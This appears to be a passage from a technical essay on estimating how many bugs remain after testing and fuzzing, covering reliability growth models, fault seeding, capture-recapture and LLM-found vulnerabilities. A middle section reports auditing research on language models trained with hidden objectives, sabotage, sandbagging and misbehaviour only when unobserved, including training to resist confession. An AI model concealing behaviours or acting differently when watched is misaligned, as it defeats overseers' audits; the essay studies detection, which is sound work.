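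Finally, the models assume that the horizontal axis measures effort. Fuzzing meets this condition better than most kinds of testing, because the operator can record the number of inputs or the processor time. Calendar dates are a poor substitute. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the web server Tomcat. In both projects, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A falling curve might therefore mean that fewer people were working on vulnerabilities, not that fewer remained.

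Even with effort recorded exactly, one campaign may provide very little data. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports 20 campaigns of AFL++ on the PDF library poppler, each lasting 23 hours, which found between 1 and 13 unique bugs. An analyst with only one of these campaigns might have to fit a two-parameter curve to the time of a single find. Chance alone could explain much of the spread between campaigns, since 20 Poisson counts with an average of six would typically range from about 2 to 11. The paper also notes that bugs can cluster in regions of the input space, so a fuzzer that stays in such a region finds more of them. When bugs are found in clusters, the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows, and the model's confidence intervals are too narrow.

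### Checking forecasts against the next failure

An analyst can test a model on data already collected by using earlier failures to predict later ones. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood set out methods for comparing models this way in 1986. After each failure, the analyst fits the model to all the failure data so far to get a probability distribution for the wait until the next failure. When that failure occurs, the analyst records the probability the model gave to a wait that short or shorter. If the model predicted an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours and the failure came after five hours, the recorded value is $1-e^{-5/20}$, or about 0.22.

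If a model's forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If failures keep coming sooner than predicted, the values bunch near 0, which means the model is too optimistic. The analyst must also check the order of the values, because a model that is too optimistic early and too pessimistic later could still produce an even spread overall.

Littlewood and Strigini accept this procedure as a way to learn which model to trust for a particular program. They say no model is accurate in all circumstances and nobody can choose the right one in advance. But the procedure tests forecasts of the next failure. At 100 hours, the two curves in the worked example predict average waits of 3.7 and 2.4 hours, and an analyst would need a fair number of further finds to tell which is right. The curves' predictions for the next 900 hours differ by a factor of about eight.

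Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, applied such tests to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities from seven and a half years of reports and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Version 2.3, released in May 1998, already contained 87 of them. Analyzing these 87 separately solves the problem of changing software, because later code can't add to their number.

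Reports of the old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. This was evidence against the possibility, raised by Rescorla in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven reliability growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed the tests for both fit and prediction, and trying seven models made it more likely that one would pass by luck. According to Musa's model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 vulnerabilities a day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42.

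Ozment and Schechter's estimate that the reports covered 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities has less support than the fitted rate. It implies that about 42 were still to be found. But if we put the two rates into the Musa-Okumoto formula, it predicts about 50 more finds in the next seven and a half years alone, and the formula has no upper limit. They report the percentage, which they call the purification level, as an estimate from the same fitted model, but they don't give the formula behind it.

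They acknowledge two other weaknesses. The reports don't show how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill, so less searching could also have produced the decline. They also counted several vulnerabilities as one if they were closely related or if a single third-party release fixed them all, which may have made the decline look steeper. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD data and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable with time.

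A recent comparison gives less reason to use the models for forecasting. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, studied 109 security bulletins published between 2011 and 2025 for Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates a user's tasks in separate virtual machines. He fitted the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models along with two S-shaped ones, in which discovery starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Yamada's S-shaped model has the formula

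$$m(t) = a\left[1-(1+bt)e^{-bt}\right],$$

and the other is a logistic curve. He compared their forecasts of the next year's number of bulletins with those of some very simple rules:

| Method | Average error, bulletins per year |
|---|---|
| Mean of the last three years | 2.67 |
| Yamada | 2.68 |
| Same number as last year | 3.20 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 4.08 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 4.08 |
| Logistic | 4.88 |

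De Gregorio acknowledges that ten forecasts per method are too few to detect small differences. But the comparison provides no evidence that any of the models forecasts better than a three-year average.

The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models also fitted the full series equally well, probably because the number of bulletins per year rose after 2014, while both formulas describe a rate that can only fall. The closest fit either formula allows is nearly a straight line, and the estimated total from Goel-Okumoto can then be almost any large number.

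Yamada's model fitted the bulletins best. It estimated a total of 240.8, with a 95% interval from 159.7 to 729.0, which would leave between about 50 and 620 bulletins still to appear. De Gregorio also fitted the models to a less complete record of 147 individual vulnerabilities. The logistic curve fitted these best and gave a total of 155.8. By these estimates, 45% of the bulletins but 94% of the vulnerabilities have already appeared, although both records describe the same operating system.

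Of the 73 bulletins since 2018, 23 concern processor microcode or speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them. No earlier bulletin does. A curve fitted to the earlier years could not have predicted that researchers would start finding these flaws. A fuzzing team faces the same problem when it adds a sanitizer that detects errors its old oracle missed.

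### How much reliability testing can prove

A limited test gives any of these methods too little evidence to verify the strictest reliability requirements. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, although the requirement formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such a strict limit isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

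Suppose that a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and that the tester had no prior opinion about its reliability. With a constant failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing as

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When *t* equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the tester must first observe a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. The rule of three gives a similar figure of three billion hours for 95% confidence in a failure rate below one per billion hours.

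A tester can claim higher reliability by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed this before testing.

The problem remains even when bugs are repaired during testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of only 3.7. They attribute this to differences in the bugs' failure rates. Testing removes the bugs with high failure rates early, so later repairs take longer to reach and improve the program less.

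Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing time a growth model would need for a target failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. That target corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testing a single copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

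They then took data from an experiment in which researchers had measured a program's failure probability after each repair. The probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these values implied that each repair cut the probability by a factor of about four. For a program that processes ten inputs a second, the target is a failure probability of $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input, which the program would reach after 23 repairs if the fitted trend continued.

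Finding the 23rd bug alone would take $1.07\times10^{14}$ inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli repeated the calculation for five other programs. In the most favourable case, each repair cut the failure probability by a factor of 37, but finding the last bug would still have taken 45,000 years. These figures assume that a line fitted to a handful of early repairs remains accurate down to probabilities billions of times smaller.

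Fuzzing can greatly shorten the calendar time. If one processor runs 1,000 inputs a second, 10,000 processors would run $1.07\times10^{14}$ inputs in about four months. But those inputs would count towards the target only if they followed the distribution that the program meets in flight, including the sequence of earlier inputs that determines its internal state. The testers would also need an oracle that recognises every wrong output. A fuzzer that detects only crashes could complete all $10^{14}$ runs and miss repeated wrong commands to the aircraft. Butler and Finelli note that checking the answer often takes much longer than running the program.

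## Checking an estimate with planted faults and a second search

Every estimate so far extrapolates from what one campaign found, which gives no information about faults the campaign never came close to triggering. A tester can get some outside information by planting a known number of faults, or by running a second search and comparing its finds with the first search's.

### Planting faults

Harlan Mills proposed the first check in a 1972 report for IBM. As *Software Quality* describes it, one member of the test team puts a known number of faults into the program, and the others then look for faults. Suppose the search recovers 15 of 20 planted faults and also finds 30 real ones. If it found the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones, the program had

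$$\hat N = \frac{30}{15/20} = \frac{30}{0.75} = 40$$

real faults, and ten remain.

With only 20 planted faults, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. A 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from about 53% to 89%, which puts the total between 34 and 57. Even a search that recovers all 20 could be missing many others, because a search that misses 14% of faults has a 5% chance of recovering all 20. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that the search misses less than 1% of faults must plant about 300 and recover every one.

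Planting more faults doesn't help if they are easier to find than the real ones. If a search finds 75% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, and it has found 30 real faults, the program had 100. The estimate would still be 40, which implies that ten faults remain instead of 70. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Musa and colleagues raised this objection in 1984, arguing that testers struggle to plant faults like those that occur naturally and that planted faults are much easier to find.

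Fuzzing benchmarks have the same difficulty. LAVA, an automatic bug-planting tool from 2016, typically makes a planted bug depend on four input bytes matching a fixed number. Some greybox fuzzers can get past such a check one byte at a time, so they could find nearly all of these bugs and still miss a real one that needs two operations in a particular order. Magma, a later benchmark, takes bugs that developers have fixed and puts them back into newer versions of the programs. These bugs are real, but the sample leaves out bugs that nobody has managed to find.

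The same limit applies when language models look for errors in a benchmark. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together found 83.3% of the known errors in BIXBench, which tests AI agents. When the models could also read summaries of agents' attempts at the tasks, they found one more error, raising the total to 87.5%. Both percentages count only errors that had already been recorded.

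### Comparing two searches

Basin suggested in 1973 that testers could do without planted faults by treating the bugs one tester finds as the known set and counting how many of them a second tester also finds. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and later counting how many of a second catch are marked.

Suppose one search finds 30 faults, a second finds 24, and 18 are common to both. The second search found 18 of the 30 known faults, or 60%. If its 24 finds are also 60% of all faults, the total is

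$$\hat N = \frac{n_1n_2}{m} = \frac{30\times24}{18} = 40,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults found by each search and $m$ is the overlap. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The searches have found 36 different faults between them, so about four remain.

The number of faults remaining is sensitive to the overlap. With 20 faults in common instead of 18, the estimate would be 36, with two faults remaining. With 16 in common, it would be 45, with seven remaining. The estimate also depends on the tester recognising when both searches have found the same fault. If the tester mistook three of the 18 common faults for different ones, the estimate would rise to 48.

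The formula assumes that a fault found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Searches can break this assumption without sharing any information. Imagine a program with 20 easy faults, which each search finds with probability 0.9, and 80 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |
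| Found by each search, on average | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Found by both, on average | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |

The estimate is 26 × 26/17, or about 40, although the program has 100 faults. Together the searches have found 35, so the tester expects five more when 65 remain. The overlap is large because both searches mostly found the easy faults, but the tester takes it as a sign that few faults are left.

More generally, let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the two searches find fault *i*, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their averages. For a large number of faults *N*, the estimate is close to

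$$\frac{N}{1+\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)/(\bar p\,\bar q)}.$$

The estimate is too low whenever faults that are hard for one search to find tend to be hard for the other. Faults that neither search can find are the extreme case. Two runs of the same fuzzer with different random numbers share a driver and a bug oracle, so both miss any fault that the driver can't reach or the oracle can't detect. A different fuzzer with a newly written driver makes a better second search.

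If the two searches tend to find different faults, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. If they find no faults in common, the formula gives an infinite total. That total is useless as a count, but the lack of overlap shows that each search misses faults the other can find.

### Tests in software inspections

Most of the evidence on comparing searches in software comes from inspections, in which several people read the same document and list its defects. Eick and colleagues first applied the method to inspections in the early 1990s, using defects that inspectors had found separately before they met. Nobody knew the true totals, so Eick's group asked the inspectors, who said the estimates seemed plausible. Their answer is weak support, since inspectors who had all missed the same defects would probably find a low estimate plausible.

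Briand and colleagues tested six estimators, including the jackknife and several of Chao's, on requirements documents with known defects. The data came from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where six to eight professionals had read each of eight documents containing 15 to 29 defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors, treated each inspector as a sampling unit, and compared the estimates from each team's data with the known total.

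The estimates were generally too low. With three inspectors, the jackknife's median error was −27%. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far off, and one estimate for a three-person team was fifteen times the true number. The researchers concluded that no estimator is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommended the jackknife, which accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

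A fuzzing team that compares just two campaigns therefore has fewer searches than the method needs, even if the campaigns are quite different. Two searches also give too little data to show how much the faults differ in difficulty. The example with easy and hard faults gives the same numbers, on average, as 40 faults that each search finds with probability 0.65.

Even the NASA totals may have been too low. Two of the four documents were real specifications, and their known defects were those people had found during later development. If other defects were never found, the estimates were even further below the true totals than they appeared. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that researchers must test the models on such naturally occurring defects before project managers rely on them.

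Asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they have found is much simpler and may also work well. In a 2000 study by El Emam and colleagues, cited by Briand and colleagues, the median error of such guesses was zero. Briand's group still wanted an objective method, because nobody else can check how an inspector arrived at a guess.

### Language models with a planted behavior

Researchers can plant a behavior in a language model by training the model on examples of the behavior or on documents that describe it. They then ask auditors who don't know the behavior to find it. These models are called model organisms. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which won 42% of the time, according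 to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

Measuring how recovery depends on the behavior requires planting more than one behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for each behavior, one for each combination of two training methods and two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

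The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, depending on the experiment, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. These are some of the results:

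| Additional tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated behavioral audit with 106 seed instructions | 30.9% |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the target's replies to many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling | Makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
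| Text completion | Makes the target continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model generated the varied inputs. When the agent had to write them itself, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behavior in 42% of runs, although it had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received a stronger form of training against confession. The operator's audit found nine kinds of troubling behavior in 500 runs. Dividing nine by these rates, as in Mills's method, would give an estimated total of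 18 or 41 kinds. The operator would therefore expect either nine or 32 undiscovered kinds, depending only on how somebody else had trained the planted models.

An average rate also doesn't show how much repeating a search would help. If every chat-only run had a 35.5% chance of success regardless of the behavior, ten runs would find almost 99% of behaviors. But the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 chat-only runs and deference to users who are wrong in only 17. When all runs tend to miss the same behavior, changing the tool helps much more than repeating the search. For example, chat-only runs rarely found that a model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, but with user sampling the agent found this in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

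The Petri results also show why a second search should be independent of the first. An agent that could only chat with the target found deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and concern for animal welfare in 60. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found deference in 41 runs but concern for animal welfare in only 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas. Running the two audits separately and combining their findings would have preserved the chat-only agent's success with animal welfare.

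### Misses after the search, and false alarms

A fuzzer's oracle detects a crash automatically, but an auditor may produce clear evidence of a behavior and then overlook it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work without concealing it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A human reviewing the results classified all five models correctly within two hours.

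The automated auditor's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. With a human reader, the same search revealed all three. The auditor had nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these warnings didn't stand out once it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. A test with planted behaviors therefore measures the whole audit only if it includes the step that turns transcripts into conclusions.

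False alarms are a separate problem because the formulas for planted faults and for two searches both assume that every find is real. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team trained two models to hide their abilities during tests and three benign models to look suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the two models that were hiding their abilities and flagged all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, one fewer than it would have by calling every model benign. A team that counted its suspicions as finds in Mills's formula would overestimate the number of real problems, while its misses could go unnoticed.

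### Whether planted behaviors resemble real ones

Musa's objection applies to these models too. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training on a single behavior changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same harmless quirk about equally often but acquired it through different kinds of training. One tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, succeeded far more often with some training methods than with others. A planted behavior can therefore match a real one and still be much easier to find.

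But planted behaviors can also be harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to chat and made their reasoning look unnatural, so Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. They had an agent try to recover the rule using the logit lens, a tool that reads likely next words from a model's intermediate layers. After retraining, the agent's accuracy tended to improve more on models that had regained more general ability. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect damage that a deployed model wouldn't have.

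Planting can also fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama one. Only seven showed their planted behavior clearly enough to use. An auditor who finds nothing in a model that hardly shows its planted behavior may have missed very little, so researchers have to confirm that the behavior is present before they count a failure as a miss.

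Kane and colleagues also built five models that misbehave only when their instructions suggest that nobody will review their answers. They tried ten ways to trigger the misbehavior without such instructions, such as writing the start of the model's answer or giving it a different character. None could distinguish the five models from controls without the hidden behavior. All ten methods lacked the condition that triggers the behavior, so an operator who treated them as separate searches would have learned nothing about the behavior from their agreement.

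The researchers' own method requires the auditor to guess the behavior but not the condition that triggers it. They train a small random fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behavior and measure how readily the model learns it. All five models learned their hidden behavior faster than their controls did. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model with no planted behavior, the results agreed with an earlier large-scale search for revealing prompts. In that search, the model had falsely claimed to have run code, but no prompts were found that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of the false-claim behavior as training all of them, and none of the other two behaviors.

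This second search uses a very different method, so its agreement with the first is better evidence than another round of prompting would be. However, Kane and colleagues chose to test the false claims because the earlier search had already found them, so the comparison doesn't show how often the new method would reveal a behavior the earlier search missed.

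## How discovery slows, and bugs found after a campaign has levelled off

Planted faults and second searches can show that a campaign missed bugs, but not whether the same fuzzer would have found them in another week. That depends on how often the fuzzer's inputs trigger each missed bug, and there are some bugs its inputs can never trigger.

### Why each new bug costs more

Suppose a program has three bugs, which a blackbox fuzzer triggers once in 1,000, once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 inputs on average. The table gives the chance that the fuzzer has found each bug by a certain point:

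| Inputs run | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Bugs found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1.73 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |

Each tenfold increase in inputs finds about one more bug, until there are no rarer ones left. Finding the same bugs sooner takes proportionally more machines, so ten machines would find each bug in a tenth of the time. Finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines. If one machine has just enough time to find the first bug, the operator needs about ten machines to find the second as well and 100 to find the third. If the series continued, only one input in a trillion would trigger the tenth bug, and a single machine running 1,000 inputs a second would take 32 years on average to find it.

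Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in real programs. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite. They also ran AFL on six other programs for several days, and on one of these, Libxml2, for three months. In most of the data, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of discoveries. On the test suite, 32 machines found only about four more vulnerabilities in eight minutes than one machine did.

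Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the time stamps of their campaigns by the number of machines, so six hours of real fuzzing represented 45 minutes on eight machines. Their second finding, that more machines find the same bugs proportionally sooner, follows from this calculation. With 512 machines, a result that took almost six hours would take 42 seconds. Real machines also have to exchange seeds. In a preliminary experiment, 32 greybox fuzzers that didn't share seeds scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

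Discovery did slow in these campaigns, but the OSS-Fuzz data cover only three doublings, and many curves look straight over such a short range. Longer runs were less regular. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 hypothetical machines covered no more branches than eight did. On Libxml2, coverage unexpectedly sped up and then followed a second, steeper line. Böhme and Falk had also removed the seed files that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs, because discovery often stopped early when the fuzzer used them. Their results therefore describe fuzzing from scratch better than they describe a mature campaign.

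To illustrate how much more computing power new bugs require, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google uses 100 times as many machines as before and finds five new critical bugs in a month. After Google fixes these, an attacker runs the same fuzzer on twice as many machines as Google. They put the attacker's chance of finding another critical bug at about 15% or less. But a doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so their law predicts 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 on average. The attacker could therefore have about an even chance of finding at least one.

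### Why the curve never seems to end

Böhme and Falk explain the pattern by assuming that rates vary enormously, with about as many species between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in a million and one in ten million. The fuzzer usually finds a species with probability *p* once it has run around 1/*p* inputs, so each doubling of the campaign brings the same number of new species within range. If there are *c* species for every factor of *e* (about 2.7) in probability, the expected gain from doubling is

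$$E[S(2n)]-E[S(n)] \approx \int_0^\infty\left(e^{-np}-e^{-2np}\right)\frac{c}{p}\,dp = c\ln 2,$$

which doesn't depend on *n*. The total grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, as in Musa and Okumoto's reliability growth model. Böhme and Falk note that this law fails if all species are equally likely or only one exists.

Under the same assumption, the expected counts are *c* singletons and *c*/2 doubletons, again regardless of *n*. The running example fits this pattern, with 12 singletons and 6 doubletons. If *c* is 12, doubling the campaign to 20,000 inputs would find about eight more species. The expected counts would still be 12 singletons and 6 doubletons, which give a Chao bound of 12 unseen species, as before. By ten million inputs, the fuzzer would have found about 83 more species than it had at 10,000, and the bound would still be 12.

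An operator who treats the bound as an estimate will therefore always think the campaign is nearly complete. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't have this problem, because it halves each time the campaign doubles in length, as does the true discovery probability.

### Continuous fuzzing of changing code

Böhme and Falk fuzzed fixed versions of their programs, whereas OSS-Fuzz fuzzes programs that developers keep changing. In Shirai and colleagues' study of about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions, bug discovery settled at a low but fairly steady rate after the early sessions. Median coverage across projects rose fastest during the first 200 sessions, then kept rising at a roughly constant rate. Its rank correlation with the number of sessions was 0.96, where 1 would mean that it never fell.

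Shirai and colleagues conclude that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage. But when they calculated the same correlation separately for each project, the median was 0.006, so coverage in a typical project showed no consistent trend. Median coverage across projects may have risen partly because the set of projects changed. The study began with 878 projects but had coverage data from only about 100 by session 2,092, and those 100 may have had better coverage all along.

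A coverage percentage can also fall while the fuzzer performs as well as before. In the cryptography library Mbed TLS, the number of lines the fuzzer executed hardly changed over 2,247 coverage reports, but developers kept adding code, so the percentage declined almost continuously.

Bugs tended to appear when coverage changed in either direction:

| Coverage during the session | Sessions that found a bug | Other sessions |
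|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Unchanged | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

A deeper search would explain the rises but not the falls, which Shirai and colleagues attribute to large changes in the code.

In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the days on which developers introduce a vulnerability, so that OSS-Fuzz could run extra sessions then. Their data covered 15 C and C++ projects over 15,210 project-days, and developers introduced a vulnerability on 347 of them. The best predictor was the fuzzer's coverage of the code that had just changed. In a simulation, the most efficient strategy based on the predictions needed 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that didn't use the predictions.

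However, running changed code isn't enough to find its bugs quickly. Shirai, Nourry and Kashiwa (2026) found that OSS-Fuzz covers more of the changed code in Python projects than in other languages but takes longer to detect bugs there. Kato and colleagues also cite a study in which the median OSS-Fuzz bug was fixed 324 days after it was introduced, although developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection. Some of that delay may have occurred before a project joined OSS-Fuzz.

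### Rare bugs and bugs out of reach

Groce and Regehr, who have spent years fuzzing compilers, describe a pattern they have often seen. A fuzzer finds many bugs in a program, developers fix them, and the fuzzer gradually slows until it finds almost no new ones. Then somebody runs a different fuzzer on the same program and finds many more.

A fuzzer can stop finding new bugs for two reasons. Some of the remaining bugs are so improbable that finding them would take an unreasonable amount of computing time. Others are impossible for it to find. For example, Csmith, a program that generates random C code to test compilers, never generates code that compares strings, so it can't find a bug in how a compiler optimises string comparisons, however long it runs.

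Groce and Regehr would usually rather have a gap in coverage than bugs that the fuzzer can reach but rarely triggers. A gap often shows where the fuzzer can't reach, and an engineer can then add a language feature or better seeds. Rare bugs are harder to deal with because engineers often have to guess which change to the fuzzer's distribution would make them more likely to appear.

Their own campaign on solc, a compiler for programs that run on blockchains, shows the difference such changes can make. They began in early February and found a few bugs at once, then nothing new for a few days. On 21 February they added several ways of mutating inputs, and the fuzzer began finding bugs again. A long gap followed, and more than a month of fuzzing, with over a billion compilations, found only a few more. On 14 May they expanded the seeds from the compiler's syntax tests to all the source files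 in its test directory. This exposed several new bugs, some in a component the fuzzer hadn't reached before.

AFL kept finding new paths during this time, even when bug discovery had practically stopped. Groce and Regehr explain that AFL can spend weeks on uninteresting variations, such as different ways for a parser to reject an input. Coverage can also stop rising while the fuzzer continues to find bugs that depend on a particular program state. Coverage saturation and bug saturation therefore need separate measurements.

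### Later finds in heavily fuzzed code

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities. Sometimes a better fuzzing setup is enough to find them. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding the two image libraries to OSS-Fuzz after they had already been widely fuzzed and audited. OSS-Fuzz found security issues in each within hours and went on to find more than 425. In the remaining cases here, language models found the bugs by reading the code and then testing whether possible flaws were real.

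Google Project Zero (2024) describes a bug in the database engine SQLite found by Big Sleep, an agent that used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for remaining related problems. SQLite uses the column number −1 to represent a condition on a row's identifier. A function in an optional extension treated this as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory before the start of an array. Big Sleep wrote a one-line query that crashed the program, and the developers fixed the bug on the day the team reported it.

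OSS-Fuzz could not have found this bug, because it built SQLite without the extension. A second fuzzing setup used an older version of the function that didn't have the bug. The team then ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours on the version that Big Sleep had examined, with seeds that contained the necessary keywords, and still didn't find it. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above about one find per 50 CPU-hours, assuming a fixed input distribution. The bug may therefore have been rare rather than unreachable for AFL, and a few more weeks might have been enough to find it.

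The case is also weaker evidence about long campaigns than SQLite's reputation might suggest, because the bug had not yet appeared in an official release and so hadn't survived years of fuzzing. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

**GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF.** In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities in projects that had been fuzzed for millions of CPU-hours. That total covers whole projects, so it doesn't show how often fuzzers had run the faulty code. According to Cyber Security News, fuzzers had rarely run the faulty code in OpenSC, which processes smart card data, because it runs only after many conditions are met.

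In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, Claude's fuzzing found nothing. SC Media reports that Claude then studied earlier security fixes and found a similar flaw that had not been fixed. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, the code assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. Claude worked out how to make the compression algorithm produce a larger output and wrote an example that overflowed the buffer. Ordinary images run the same code without overflowing it, so a fuzzer that covered every line could still miss the bug.

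The best-documented case of a bug in covered code is an FFmpeg bug described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports on tests of a later Anthropic model. FFmpeg decodes video frames in sections called slices, and a table records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. An entry of 65,535 means that the block belongs to no slice, but the slice counter can also reach that number. A frame with 65,536 slices therefore makes the decoder treat a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and write outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a change in 2010 made it a vulnerability.

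Anthropic states that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. That is less testing than it sounds, because AFL ran that many inputs on libjpeg-turbo in under an hour, and a single video can run the same line many times. The rarity of the triggering input matters more. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, while the bug needs thousands. Most of the extra slices would run code that earlier ones had already run, so coverage feedback would give a greybox fuzzer almost no sign that it was getting closer. A fuzzer that set its limit on input file size too low could not reach the bug at all.

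Carlini and colleagues checked the suspected FFmpeg bugs with AddressSanitizer and report no false positives. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches. The crash and the patches confirm that the bug was real, but only Anthropic's own statement supports the figure of five million.

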